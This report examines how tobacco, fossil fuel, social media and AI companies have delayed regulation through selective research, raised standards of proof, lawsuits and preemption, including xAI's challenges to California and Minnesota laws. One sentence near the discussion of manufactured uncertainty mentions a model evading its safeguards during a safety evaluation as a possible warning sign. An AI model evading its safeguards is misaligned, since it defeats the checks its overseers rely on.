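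An association this strong is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have chosen authors who already agreed with it. Either way, the effect was much the same for a legislator trying to learn whether passive smoking was dangerous. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them, so most readers couldn't take the funding into account.

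### Publicizing only the favorable results

Companies can also study their own products and publish only the results that suit them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Facebook employees published a paper on a measure that seemed to reduce hate speech, but say they know of no published Facebook study of an unsuccessful one. The company has probably tried several measures that failed. Unless it publishes those results too, outsiders cannot tell whether the reported measure reduced hate speech or merely coincided with a drop in it.

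The choice of statistical standard can have a similar effect. In one study of whether Facebook improved well-being, Meta's researchers counted a result as significant if the probability of one that strong occurring by chance was below 10 percent. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election used a much stricter method. In one of them, people who left the platform cast 2.6 percent fewer votes for Donald Trump. The probability of such a result by chance was 1.5 percent before correction and 7.6 percent after it, so the effect did not count as significant, although it would have under the well-being study's standard.

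Researchers who test many outcomes at once need to correct for the number of tests, or they will mistake some coincidences for effects. But applying this strict standard to harms and a looser one to benefits makes a product look better, even if each study is defensible by itself.

Some research is never published. In 2025 four Meta employees gave Congress documents that they said showed the company hiding research on dangers to children. They also said that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children using its virtual reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy. Avoiding research is safer for a company than hiding it, because it leaves no documents for a court to find.

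### Attacking researchers and withholding data

If outside scientists find harm, a company can try to discredit them. In a 2001 press release, ExxonMobil said of a well-known graph of rising temperatures that the "error bars are huge, yet some prefer to ignore them." The company used a stated margin of error, a normal part of scientific work, to accuse others of dishonesty.

A company has more power over scientists it employs. Jones and Sunderland, who work for a group that campaigns for technology regulation, cite a 2021 Reuters report that Google required extra review of papers on sensitive topics. Reviewers had asked for changes to at least three AI papers to avoid casting Google's technology in a negative light. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that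 Google fired her for refusing to retract it, while Google said she had resigned. Either way, other employees could see the risk of publishing similar work.

Technology companies also have more control over evidence of harm than cigarette makers did. A university could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, but the company that runs a social network or chatbot owns the records of how people use it. Many social media companies gave researchers wide access to data in the mid-2010s and later restricted it. Privacy is a legitimate reason for restricting access, since researchers can misuse personal data too, but the restrictions also make any harm harder to prove.

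### Raising the standard of proof

A company can accept every study and still argue that the evidence isn't strong enough to justify a rule. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares this with recent statements about AI to show how similar they sound. The paper calls the wider pattern a "Deny and Delay Playbook," which industries also used in debates over acid rain and the ozone layer.

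How much proof a government should demand depends on what each mistake would cost. The $10 billion rule described earlier would prevent $30 billion of damage if the product is harmful. If no better evidence is coming, the rule is worth adopting once the probability of harm is above one third. Demanding 95 percent certainty would make sense only if the rule cost almost as much as the damage. Scientists often require strong evidence before they announce a discovery, and a company can make it sound like common sense to require the same for a law.

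Companies can also raise the standard of proof as the evidence improves. After animal experiments, a company can ask for human studies, then for larger ones, and then for proof of exactly how the product causes disease. It can keep asking indefinitely because no body of evidence is ever complete.

### How true results can mislead policymakers

Lying about research is risky because someone may find out. Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to see whether a propagandist could succeed without lying. In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Those who favor the new treatment test it on patients and share the results with colleagues. Everyone then revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Policymakers do no research. They start out doubtful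 about the new treatment and learn from some of the scientists. The propagandist wants policymakers to keep believing in the old treatment, so it sends them every result in which the new one did badly. In the tobacco case, the propagandist wants to obscure the fact that smoking is harmful.

In many runs of the model, the scientists became nearly certain of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite, even though every result the policymakers received was real.

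The strategy works because small studies often come out wrong by chance. If the new treatment succeeds 55 percent of the time, a study of ten patients will still show fewer than five successes about 26 percent of the time, while a study of 1,000 patients will show fewer than 500 successes less than 0.1 percent of the time.

Suppose 20 small studies examine a harmful product, and each has a 30 percent chance of missing the harm. About six will find no harm, and the manufacturer can publicize all six without misreporting anything. A legislator who read all 20 would see about 14 showing harm and have little reason for doubt.

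But suppose the legislator starts with a 50 percent estimate that the product is harmful, sees only the six studies that found nothing, and takes them for the whole record. If studies of a harmless product find nothing 95 percent of the time, each null result multiplies the odds of harm by 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. After six of them, the estimate falls to about 0.1 percent. Each study that found harm would multiply the odds by 0.70/0.05, or 14. Reading two of those would raise the estimate to only 16 percent, and reading a third would raise it to 73 percent.

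In the model, policymakers were also harder to mislead when they listened to more scientists. Adding scientists did not help if policymakers still listened to the same number, because the extra studies gave the propagandist more wrong results to choose from. Larger studies helped a great deal. In the example, putting the same subjects into four studies, each five times as large, would leave less than a 1 percent chance that any of them missed the harm. A propagandist with a research budget therefore does best by running as many tiny studies as possible and publishing only those that find no harm.

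In the model, a propagandist can also delay a policymaker's acceptance of the truth without preventing it. On average, the policymaker's belief in the truth after each round is the previous belief multiplied by two numbers, one above 1 for the scientists' influence and one below 1 for the propagandist's. Suppose these are 1.10 and 0.95. Without the propagandist, belief would rise from 25 to 50 percent in about eight rounds. With the propagandist, the combined multiplier is 1.045, and the same rise takes about 16 rounds. That is enough for a company that only wants to delay regulation.

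Journalists can have the same effect by accident. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a reporter who always presented one study from each side, the policymakers accepted the truth more slowly. From 1949 to 1987, the federal Fairness Doctrine required US broadcasters to cover controversial topics in a balanced way, and the tobacco industry used it to demand airtime for its side.

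The policymakers in the model are more gullible than real ones, because they never consider that someone with an interest in the outcome chose which results they see. A legislator who receives six studies from a cigarette company should ask what other studies found. The model therefore shows that selection can mislead people who reason correctly from what they are given, but not how often this has happened. It also explains why an industry would want to send its studies through a research committee with a neutral-sounding name.

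### How AI companies argue against regulation

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) looked for similar behavior by AI companies. Regulatory capture means that public bodies come to serve the companies they oversee. The team listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to it, including lobbying, funding research and playing down risks, and searched 100 news articles for them. Seventy-five were Reuters reports from around the time of three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and the other 25 came from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum.

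The team counted 249 instances. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 percent, and appeals to the national interest came third. In this sample, the AI industry's most common arguments were about the drawbacks of regulation, whereas cigarette makers had mainly disputed the evidence of harm.

The numbers are less reliable than they appear. Two people read each article independently, and before they discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then resolved their differences by discussion and dropped any mechanisms they could not agree on. The results also depended on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the forum but only 3 percent of the Reuters reports.

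Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether it changed any rule. They also did not test whether the arguments were true. Some rules do stifle innovation, so a company that says so may be right. The study is most useful as a list of things to look for.

### Whether AI companies manufacture doubt

AI companies may be using safety research to hold off binding rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies present evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, as rigorous enough to support their own promises but too immature to support a law. In 2024, a California bill would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the "nascency" of the science of evaluation was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI had also called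 the science nascent the year before. Yet both companies' voluntary policies rely on evaluations to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

The two positions can be consistent. If a test proves faulty, a company can rewrite its own policy in weeks, while a legislature may need years to amend a statute. This is a fair argument for flexible laws, but it does little to justify having no laws. Yew and Judge claim only that the safety techniques can also serve to keep regulators away, not that the techniques fail.

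A different accusation is that AI companies exaggerate danger. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the European watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophe to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. Kayser-Bril contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers, who answered every finding with "More research is needed." Meta and YouTube still argue this way about social media, and their experts told a court in 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction.

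This theory is hard to reconcile with the industry's response to California's 2024 bill. The bill applied only to a narrow class of advanced models, so it should have suited companies that warned of catastrophe to steer politicians away from other rules. Yet AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes large parts of the technology industry fighting it "with all their might." Many scientists with no AI company to protect have issued the same warnings. Kayser-Bril offers no internal documents, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the message worked than that they planned it together.

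The uncertainty may also be real. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe because there are no past cases to learn from. Scientists in 1953 could compare smokers with nonsmokers, but much of the argument about AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Even existing models are hard to assess. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that a model's safety test score does not show how it will behave once people use it. The industry might not welcome this doubt, because it undermines claims that a model is safe as much as claims that it is dangerous.

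Casper and colleagues accept that people who ask for more evidence about AI are a varied group and often sincere. But they criticize one prominent appeal for "evidence-based" AI policy because five of its 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. A later version said several authors had other affiliations, without naming them. Casper and colleagues object mainly to using a lack of evidence as a reason to postpone rules that would produce that evidence, such as a duty to report how a model was tested.

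Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. Cigarettes changed slowly enough for research to catch up, but if a careful study of AI takes two years and companies replace their models every few months, its results will describe a model that is no longer on sale. A company could then truthfully say that nobody has shown its current model to be harmful, and could keep saying so indefinitely.

### What evidence reaches US regulators

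If AI companies wanted to confuse regulators with selected studies, public comments would be an obvious place to do it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examined 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to US agencies about 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI.

Companies cited less evidence than any other group except private individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, trade associations and civil society groups cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as companies. Companies mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Tran and colleagues see little sign that companies use comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical material, but they think the industry's calls for evidence-based policy conflict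 with how little evidence it supplied.

Self-citation was common in every group. Thirty-eight organizations accounted for 55 percent of it, and only ten of them were companies. Of the companies' own research that they cited, 64 percent was in preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Preprints are normal in AI research, though, and made up 42 percent of all the research cited. An agency that refused to consider them would miss much of the newest evidence, including evidence of harm.

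The study counted sources but did not assess whether they were accurate or fairly chosen. It also left out reports attached to comments, so it would have missed any commissioned study that a company submitted as an appendix. Companies may leave the detailed work to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate. Companies also have other ways to reach officials. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that people from the technology industry made up the overwhelming majority of participants in six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024.

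### Telling manufactured from honest uncertainty

When a company says too little is known about harm, a practical way to test whether its doubts are honest is to ask what evidence would change its mind and whether it will help independent researchers look for that evidence. A company with honest doubts should be able to name the evidence and, within reason, agree to help. One that wants delay has reason to avoid both, because a clear answer would limit its later objections and open data might settle the question.

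The company should apply the same standard of evidence to benefits as to harms. If it advertises a benefit on the strength of one small study, it can't reasonably dismiss evidence of harm from three larger ones. Where internal documents are available, regulators can compare them with the company's public statements, as Supran and colleagues did with Exxon.

By this test, the leading AI companies do better than the cigarette makers in one respect. Their voluntary policies name, in advance, abilities that would require stronger safeguards if a model had them. But the companies choose those thresholds, run many of the tests themselves and can rewrite the policies. We can learn more from whether a company supports laws that would let outsiders check. Reporting requirements cost little compared with restrictions on a product and are a way to improve the science, so immature science is a poor reason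 to oppose them.

An honest company can fail the test because it has to withhold data to protect its users' privacy or to keep a dangerous technique from spreading. Some questions also have no decisive experiment. Conclusive proof that an unprecedented catastrophe is possible might come only when it happens. Regulators can instead ask the company which earlier signs it would accept as sufficient, such as a model evading its safeguards during a safety evaluation, and record the answer before anyone runs the evaluation.

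## How lawsuits hold up rules

A company that can't stop a rule by disputing the evidence can still ask a court to strike it down. The rule normally stays in force during the case, so lawsuits mainly cause delay when a judge suspends the rule before deciding the case, or strikes it down and the agency has to start again.

### From complaint to final ruling

The company begins by suing the agency that wrote the rule or, if a legislature wrote it, the official who would enforce it. It must have standing, which means the rule harms it or soon will. It can often choose among several courts and will prefer one whose judges seem sympathetic.

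It may then ask for early relief. A stay suspends the rule, and a preliminary injunction forbids the government to enforce it. A company that can't wait even a few weeks can ask for a temporary restraining order, which works like an injunction but lasts only a short time. Under *Winter v. NRDC*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision, a company that wants a preliminary injunction has to show that:

- it will probably win the case;
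- it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
- the balance of hardships favors it;
- an injunction would serve the public interest.

Courts apply a very similar test to stays.

Harm is irreparable if a later ruling could not make up for it. The cost of complying with a rule often doesn't qualify, although some judges count it because companies usually can't recover damages from a government. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that losing the freedom to speak, even for a short time, is irreparable harm. A company fighting an expensive rule therefore has a reason to describe it as a restriction on speech.

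After deciding whether to suspend the rule during the case, the judge considers whether it is lawful. The losing side can appeal, and if the rule was upheld, its challengers can ask the higher court to suspend it in the meantime. If the judge strikes the rule down, the agency can try to fix the fault, but it usually has to publish a new proposal and take comments again. Opponents can then sue over the new rule.

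For a company with a weak case, a stay that suspends the rule during the lawsuit is worth much more than the chance of winning. Take the earlier example of a rule that costs a company $1 billion a year. Suppose its lawsuit will last three years and has a 10 percent chance of success, and that the agency would need another five years to replace the rule if the court struck it down. Without a stay, the company pays for three years and then has a 10 percent chance of five years' relief, which is worth about $320 million today at a discount rate of 8 percent. A stay would save the company a further $2.7 billion, even if it lost the case. The stay and the chance of winning would be worth roughly the same only if that chance were about 82 percent.

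### The asbestos ban of 1989

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral whose fibers cause lung cancer and other fatal diseases. The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering restrictions, and in July 1989 it issued a rule banning almost all asbestos products in stages from 1990 to 1997. Asbestos companies challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In October 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, the court struck down most of the ban, leaving it in place only for new uses of asbestos and a few products that companies had already stopped making.

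The judges objected that the Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately, and that the agency had not worked out the costs and benefits of measures milder than a ban. They did not dispute that asbestos is dangerous, but they faulted the agency for not checking whether some substitutes were safer. Cars with asbestos-free brakes, for example, might crash more often. The EPA itself estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over 13 years, at a cost of $128 million to $227 million.

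Some of this criticism was fair. The EPA had relied on exposure estimates it revealed only after its public hearings ended, so the companies had no proper chance to contest them. But the agency had already spent ten years on the rule, and the court was now asking it to analyze a series of milder alternatives for each product.

The EPA could have tried again but didn't, and it completed no other ban on an existing chemical under the same power until after Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In March 2024, almost 35 years after its first attempt, it banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States. Some chlorine plants have up to 12 years to stop using it.

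Industry groups also challenged the new ban in the Fifth Circuit. In June 2025 the EPA, now under the second Trump administration, told the court it would reconsider the ban and expected this to take about 30 months. The agency dropped the plan in July, which left the ban in force and the lawsuits pending.

American asbestos use fell from a peak of about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to only a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s. Most of that decline happened without a ban, as injury lawsuits and public fear drove companies to other materials, so the 1991 ruling did not lead to 35 years of heavy use. The ruling probably did more harm by discouraging the EPA from restricting other chemicals, much as the 1992 decision on air contaminants discouraged OSHA from combining its standards.

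### Graphic cigarette warnings

In June 2009 Congress ordered the FDA to require color pictures of the effects of smoking on the top half of cigarette packs, front and back. Canada had required pictures since 2001. The FDA met its two-year deadline, issuing nine warnings in June 2011 and giving companies until September 2012 to comply.

Five tobacco companies sued in Washington, D.C., arguing that the government was forcing them to advertise against their own product. A judge granted a preliminary injunction in November 2011, and in August 2012 the D.C. Circuit struck down the warnings 2–1. The majority found no good evidence that the pictures would reduce smoking. The FDA had estimated that they would cut the smoking rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

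The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court, and the FDA went back to do more research. By October 2016 it still had not proposed new warnings, so health groups sued it for taking too long. A judge ruled in 2018 that the agency had broken the law by delaying, and later gave it until March 2020 to finish. The FDA issued 11 new warnings that month.

Tobacco companies sued again in April 2020, this time in Texas. The judge repeatedly postponed the compliance date, at first with the FDA's agreement because of the pandemic. In December 2022 he ruled that the warnings violated the companies' freedom of speech. The Fifth Circuit reversed him in March 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal that November. But the companies had also argued that the FDA exceeded its powers by requiring 11 warnings when the 2009 statute listed nine. In January 2025 the same judge found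 that this argument would probably succeed and suspended the rule again.

| Period | What was happening | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2009 to June 2011 | FDA writes the first warnings | 2 years |
| June 2011 to August 2012 | Companies challenge them and win | 1 year 2 months |
| August 2012 to March 2020 | FDA writes replacements | 7 years 7 months |
| March 2020 to January 2025 | Companies challenge the replacements | 4 years 10 months |

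After those fifteen and a half years, US law still did not require pictures on cigarette packs. The FDA spent seven and a half of those years writing replacement warnings, and finished them only because a court set a deadline. The companies had made the replacements necessary, but it is hard to hold them responsible for all of that delay. The second lawsuit better shows how a company can lose and still gain time. The companies lost their free-speech argument in the Fifth Circuit four years after they sued, and they did not have to print any pictures in the meantime.

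### How often the tobacco industry wins

The tobacco industry has lost most of the cases that researchers have counted. In a 2004 paper in *Tobacco Control*, Nixon, Mahmoud and Glantz collected lawsuits that the industry had brought or threatened against local governments in the United States. The industry lost or dropped 16 of the 27 cases in which it claimed that state law implicitly overrode a local ordinance. It never won by claiming that an ordinance violated the constitutional right to equal protection. It did best where a state legislature had explicitly reserved tobacco regulation for the state.

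Elsewhere, governments have won more consistently. In *The role of public law-based litigation in tobacco companies’ strategies*, Steele, Gilmore and colleagues (2016) searched for rulings from 2004 to 2014 in wealthy countries that had joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. Governments won all six of the rulings they found, which came from the UK, Australia and Canada. The paper reports that the industry won one of the six cases, but the win it describes dates from 1995, before the search period. The six rulings upheld limits on tobacco advertising in England and Canada, bans on cigarette vending machines in England and Scotland, Scotland's power to pass such laws, and Australia's plain packaging requirement.

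The largest of these counts, in *The impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Zhou, Liberman and Ricafort, 2018), covers 96 judgments from 26 jurisdictions between 2005 and 2017. Governments won completely in 70 of them, or 73 percent. Challengers won 19, although appeals courts later reversed two. Most of the remaining judgments upheld a measure with changes. The tobacco industry brought most of the cases, but smokers, shops and filmmakers brought some.

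These counts don't measure how much delay the lawsuits caused. Steele and colleagues excluded purely procedural decisions, and Zhou and colleagues excluded preliminary orders unless they ended the case. Stays and injunctions are preliminary orders, so both studies left out most of the rulings that determine whether a rule is in force during a lawsuit. Both would count a government win after a five-year stay the same as a win without a stay.

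There are other reasons not to read the win rates too literally. Zhou and colleagues warn that the editors of legal databases choose which cases to include, and that one country may split a dispute into several cases where another would hear it as one. They recommend treating their cases as illustrations rather than a dataset. The study by Steele and colleagues is very small and leaves out the United States.

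Steele and colleagues ask why tobacco companies keep suing if they rarely win. They suggest that a lawsuit may be a way to delay a law, and that it also takes up the time of a country's few tobacco control experts. They cite no company document that states this purpose, so the motive is an inference, though a reasonable one given the industry's history. Companies that lose may have to pay the government's legal costs as well as their own, as the court ordered in the Australian case.

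### Why a threat can be enough

Win rates also leave out the rules that governments abandon when a company threatens to sue. Suppose 100 towns consider restricting cigarette sales, and a tobacco company threatens to sue them all. If 80 give up, and 16 of the other 20 win in court, the company has lost 80 percent of its cases but prevented 84 percent of the restrictions.

A town sued over a rule can have good reasons to give up even if its lawyers expect to win. In US cases about constitutional rights, a government that loses usually has to pay the winner's lawyers as well as its own, but a government that wins still pays its own. If each side would spend $1 million and the town has a 20 percent chance of losing, the town should expect to pay $1.2 million, or 12 percent of a $10 million annual budget. The company should expect to pay $800,000, which is little for a business with billions in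 sales. The lawsuit may also frighten other towns into dropping similar rules.

Tobacco companies have sued cities as well as national governments. Amul, Tan and van der Eijk (2020), in *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia*, found records of 39 industry lawsuits against governments in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. Thirty-five were against national governments, and four were against the cities of Jakarta and Bogor in Indonesia and Balanga in the Philippines. Jakarta and Bogor had smoke-free laws. Balanga, a small city, had tried to create a "tobacco-free generation" by permanently barring sales to people born since 2000. Amul and colleagues say the industry used these lawsuits to intimidate local governments. Their evidence comes from other published studies, which are more likely to cover dramatic disputes than towns that quietly gave up.

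Steele and colleagues argue that governments should ignore threats to sue because governments usually win. That is good advice for a national health ministry, but a town has to pay its lawyers even if it will probably win. It may need help from a state government or a health charity, or it may need a larger city to have defended a similar law first.

### When courts are right to stop a rule

A government can also lose because its rule is unlawful or badly supported. In four of the cases that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, the government lost because it had imposed a measure by decree when only the legislature had the power to do so. If courts allowed this, tobacco control would be easier, but officials could also bypass legislatures on other subjects.

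Losing in court can lead a government to write a better law. Canada restricted tobacco advertising in 1988, and its Supreme Court struck down parts of the statute in 1995 for violating freedom of expression. Parliament passed a revised version, which the industry challenged on the same grounds. This time the government presented far more evidence about the harm of tobacco and the effect of advertising on young people, and the court unanimously upheld the law in 2007. According to Steele and colleagues, the chief justice said the new evidence was a significant factor. But replacing the law and defending it took 12 years, and the government could have gathered much of that evidence before the first case.

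Technology companies have also had legitimate victories in court. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found that a California law on social media probably violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The law required companies to report how they moderated content such as hate speech. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which does not run a social network, supported the challenge because it feared that states would impose similar duties on news organizations. *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a judge struck down a California law against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Delays from suspending unlawful rules are an unavoidable drawback of letting courts review laws.

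### xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has used free-speech arguments against state AI laws in two lawsuits. The first concerns a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data used to train their systems. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information. The governor signed the law in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

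xAI sued three days before that date, according to the timeline in PPC Land (2026). It argued that the law was too vague, that it would take the company's trade secrets without compensation, and that it violated the First Amendment by compelling speech. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4.

The free-speech dispute was mostly about which test to apply. A law that regulates ordinary speech because of its content usually has to pass strict scrutiny, and few do. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Commercial speech gets less protection. Under *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court decision, the law only has to directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Courts apply an even milder test, from the 1985 decision in *Zauderer*,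 to some requirements to disclose plain facts.

The choice of test also mattered for cigarette warnings. The D.C. Circuit applied *Central Hudson* in 2012 and struck down the warnings, while the Fifth Circuit applied *Zauderer* in 2024 and found the new ones constitutional. The warnings and the evidence for them had changed by then, so the test may not explain the whole difference.

Bernal treated the California law as a regulation of commercial speech, because it gives customers information they can use to choose between AI models. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, might check whether a model's training data included medical research. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he applied *Central Hudson* and found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that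 it was likely to win. More evidence could still show that the summaries don't help customers much or that the law requires more than necessary.

He rejected the trade-secret argument on the more basic ground that xAI had described in general terms how a company's choice of data could be valuable, without saying what was distinctive about its own. Explaining a secret to a court risks exposing it, but courts can keep such evidence confidential. Without that evidence, a judge can't tell a real secret from an ordinary list of datasets.

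xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18, 2026. It had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for free speech, asked the court to uphold Bernal's ruling on that issue. It argues that companies shouldn't be the ones to decide what the public learns about their AI systems.

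So far, xAI's lawsuit has not suspended California's law. xAI published a short disclosure the day after it sued, although it believes the law may require more. The case could still cause some delay if it makes California reluctant to demand a fuller disclosure before the appeal ends, though this would be hard to detect from outside.

### xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban

xAI's second lawsuit concerns a Minnesota law against AI "nudification," which means turning a photograph of a real person into a realistic image that shows intimate parts of the body. The law forbids companies to let users make such images and carries penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. Only one of the 198 legislators who voted opposed it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026), in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, cites an estimate that Grok generated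 about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days after xAI added a new image editing feature. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

xAI doesn't claim a right to produce such images of children, and its own policies already forbid users to undress real people. It argues that the law is too broad. Gizmodo reports that xAI's examples of images the law might cover include shirtless men, people in swimwear, and a satirical picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. A law that bans a large amount of lawful speech along with harmful images can be unconstitutional even if its purpose is good. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

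The early rulings depended on when xAI sued. The state enacted the law on May 7, 2026, and it took effect on August 1. xAI sued on July 27 and asked for emergency relief two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. He reasoned that a company in real fear of irreparable harm would have acted sooner. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest favored the state "steeply." According to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, AI Challenge Watch's page on the case, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

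Almost three months is not unusually long to prepare a constitutional case, and xAI disputes that it delayed. But courts have good reason to discourage last-minute requests, which leave the other side and the judge only days to consider a difficult question. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, had taken a similar view in February 2026, when it let the state keep enforcing a ban on election deepfakes because the legislator who sought an injunction had waited 16 months (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026).

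Minnesota's nudification ban changed Grok while the ban was in force. According to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in the state and that its filters were intervening in over 10 percent more of the image-editing requests from there. The change came within weeks, before any court had decided whether the law was constitutional.

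xAI appealed and asked for the law to be suspended during the appeal. Frank refused that as well, but on October 2 the Eighth Circuit granted the request, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The ban had been in force for two months. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) noted. It is therefore unclear whether the judges thought that xAI would probably win, or disagreed with Frank about the delay, or simply wanted to prevent possible harm to free speech while they considered the case.

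The order also changed who benefits from a slow case. Until October, a long appeal would have suited Minnesota because the law was in force. Now, the longer the appeal takes, the longer the state goes without enforcing the ban, even if it eventually wins. Appeals over early relief can also delay the final decision. In the election deepfake case, the challengers lost their first request in January 2025, appealed, and agreed with the state to pause the rest of the case. A year later, the appeals court pointed out that the trial judge could probably have settled the whole dispute in that time, according to an excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The state could still enforce its deepfake law during that pause, but a similar pause in the nudification case would extend the suspension, so Minnesota now has the stronger reason to ask for a quick ruling.

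## Preemption in tobacco and other industries

A lawsuit usually attacks one rule, so suing hundreds of towns is expensive. In 1994, Thomas Lauria of the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' trade association, told a newspaper, "You can't sue every place every time." The remark appears in *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption*, a collection of industry quotations from the campaign group Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights. An industry losing in many places can instead ask a higher level of government for one weaker law that overrides all the local ones.

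### Why industries prefer a higher level of government

Persuading one legislature is usually cheaper than persuading hundreds of town councils. Suppose 200 towns consider restricting smoking, and a company can defeat 90 percent of the proposals by spending $100,000 on each. It spends $20 million, and 20 towns pass restrictions anyway. Now suppose the company first spends $5 million lobbying for a state law that forbids local restrictions, with a 60 percent chance of success, and fights the towns only if that fails. On average, it will spend $13 million and face eight local restrictions. The state law would also bind towns that haven't considered restrictions yet.

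Companies also tend to have more influence in state capitals, where they employ full-time lobbyists. Raymond Pritchard of the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson wrote in 1986 that the industry's record of defeating state restrictions was "reasonably good" but that its local record was "somewhat less encouraging." Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, said in 1995, "We could never win at the local level."

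Local rules also spread if nobody stops them. The CDC's 2011 report *State Preemption of Local Tobacco Control Policies* describes how towns began banning smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars in the 1990s, and many states followed in the next decade. Limits on cigarette vending machines also started in towns and later became state and federal policy. When one town bans smoking in restaurants, its neighbors can see whether customers stay away. Blocking the first few towns can therefore prevent rules in places that would have acted only after seeing the results.

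### The tobacco campaign

In a 1994 internal document, Tina Walls of Philip Morris wrote that the company was "dead serious about achieving pre-emption in all 50 states." She compared anti-smoking groups to Pac-Man, gobbling up one community at a time. Ellen Merlo, also of Philip Morris, explained that year that people who can't smoke at work or in restaurants will smoke less and buy fewer cigarettes. These documents are better evidence of the industry's purpose than Crawford's account, because Walls and Merlo were describing their own employer's plans and Crawford had turned against the industry after getting cancer.

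*Preemption in tobacco control* (Siegel, Carol and Jordan, 1997) counted about 1,006 communities with tobacco control ordinances by the end of 1995. It found that the tobacco industry had responded by advancing preemptive legislation in 29 states. The number of states adopting new preemptive tobacco laws peaked in the 1990s, according to the CDC.

Most attempts at preemption failed. In 1996, legislators introduced 26 bills containing it, and only two became law. But each success took power away from many towns at once, so the industry didn't need to win often.

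Siegel and his co-authors describe how the tobacco industry attached preemption to bills that health groups wanted. Supporters then had to give up either the statewide restriction or stronger local ones. The federal Synar amendment of 1992 required states to outlaw tobacco sales to minors or lose some federal grants. Since states had to pass such laws anyway, the industry could try to add preemption to them. *Preemption in Tobacco Control* (Crosbie and Schmidt, 2020) lists front groups and legal threats among the industry's other methods, and reports that preemption divided the health community.

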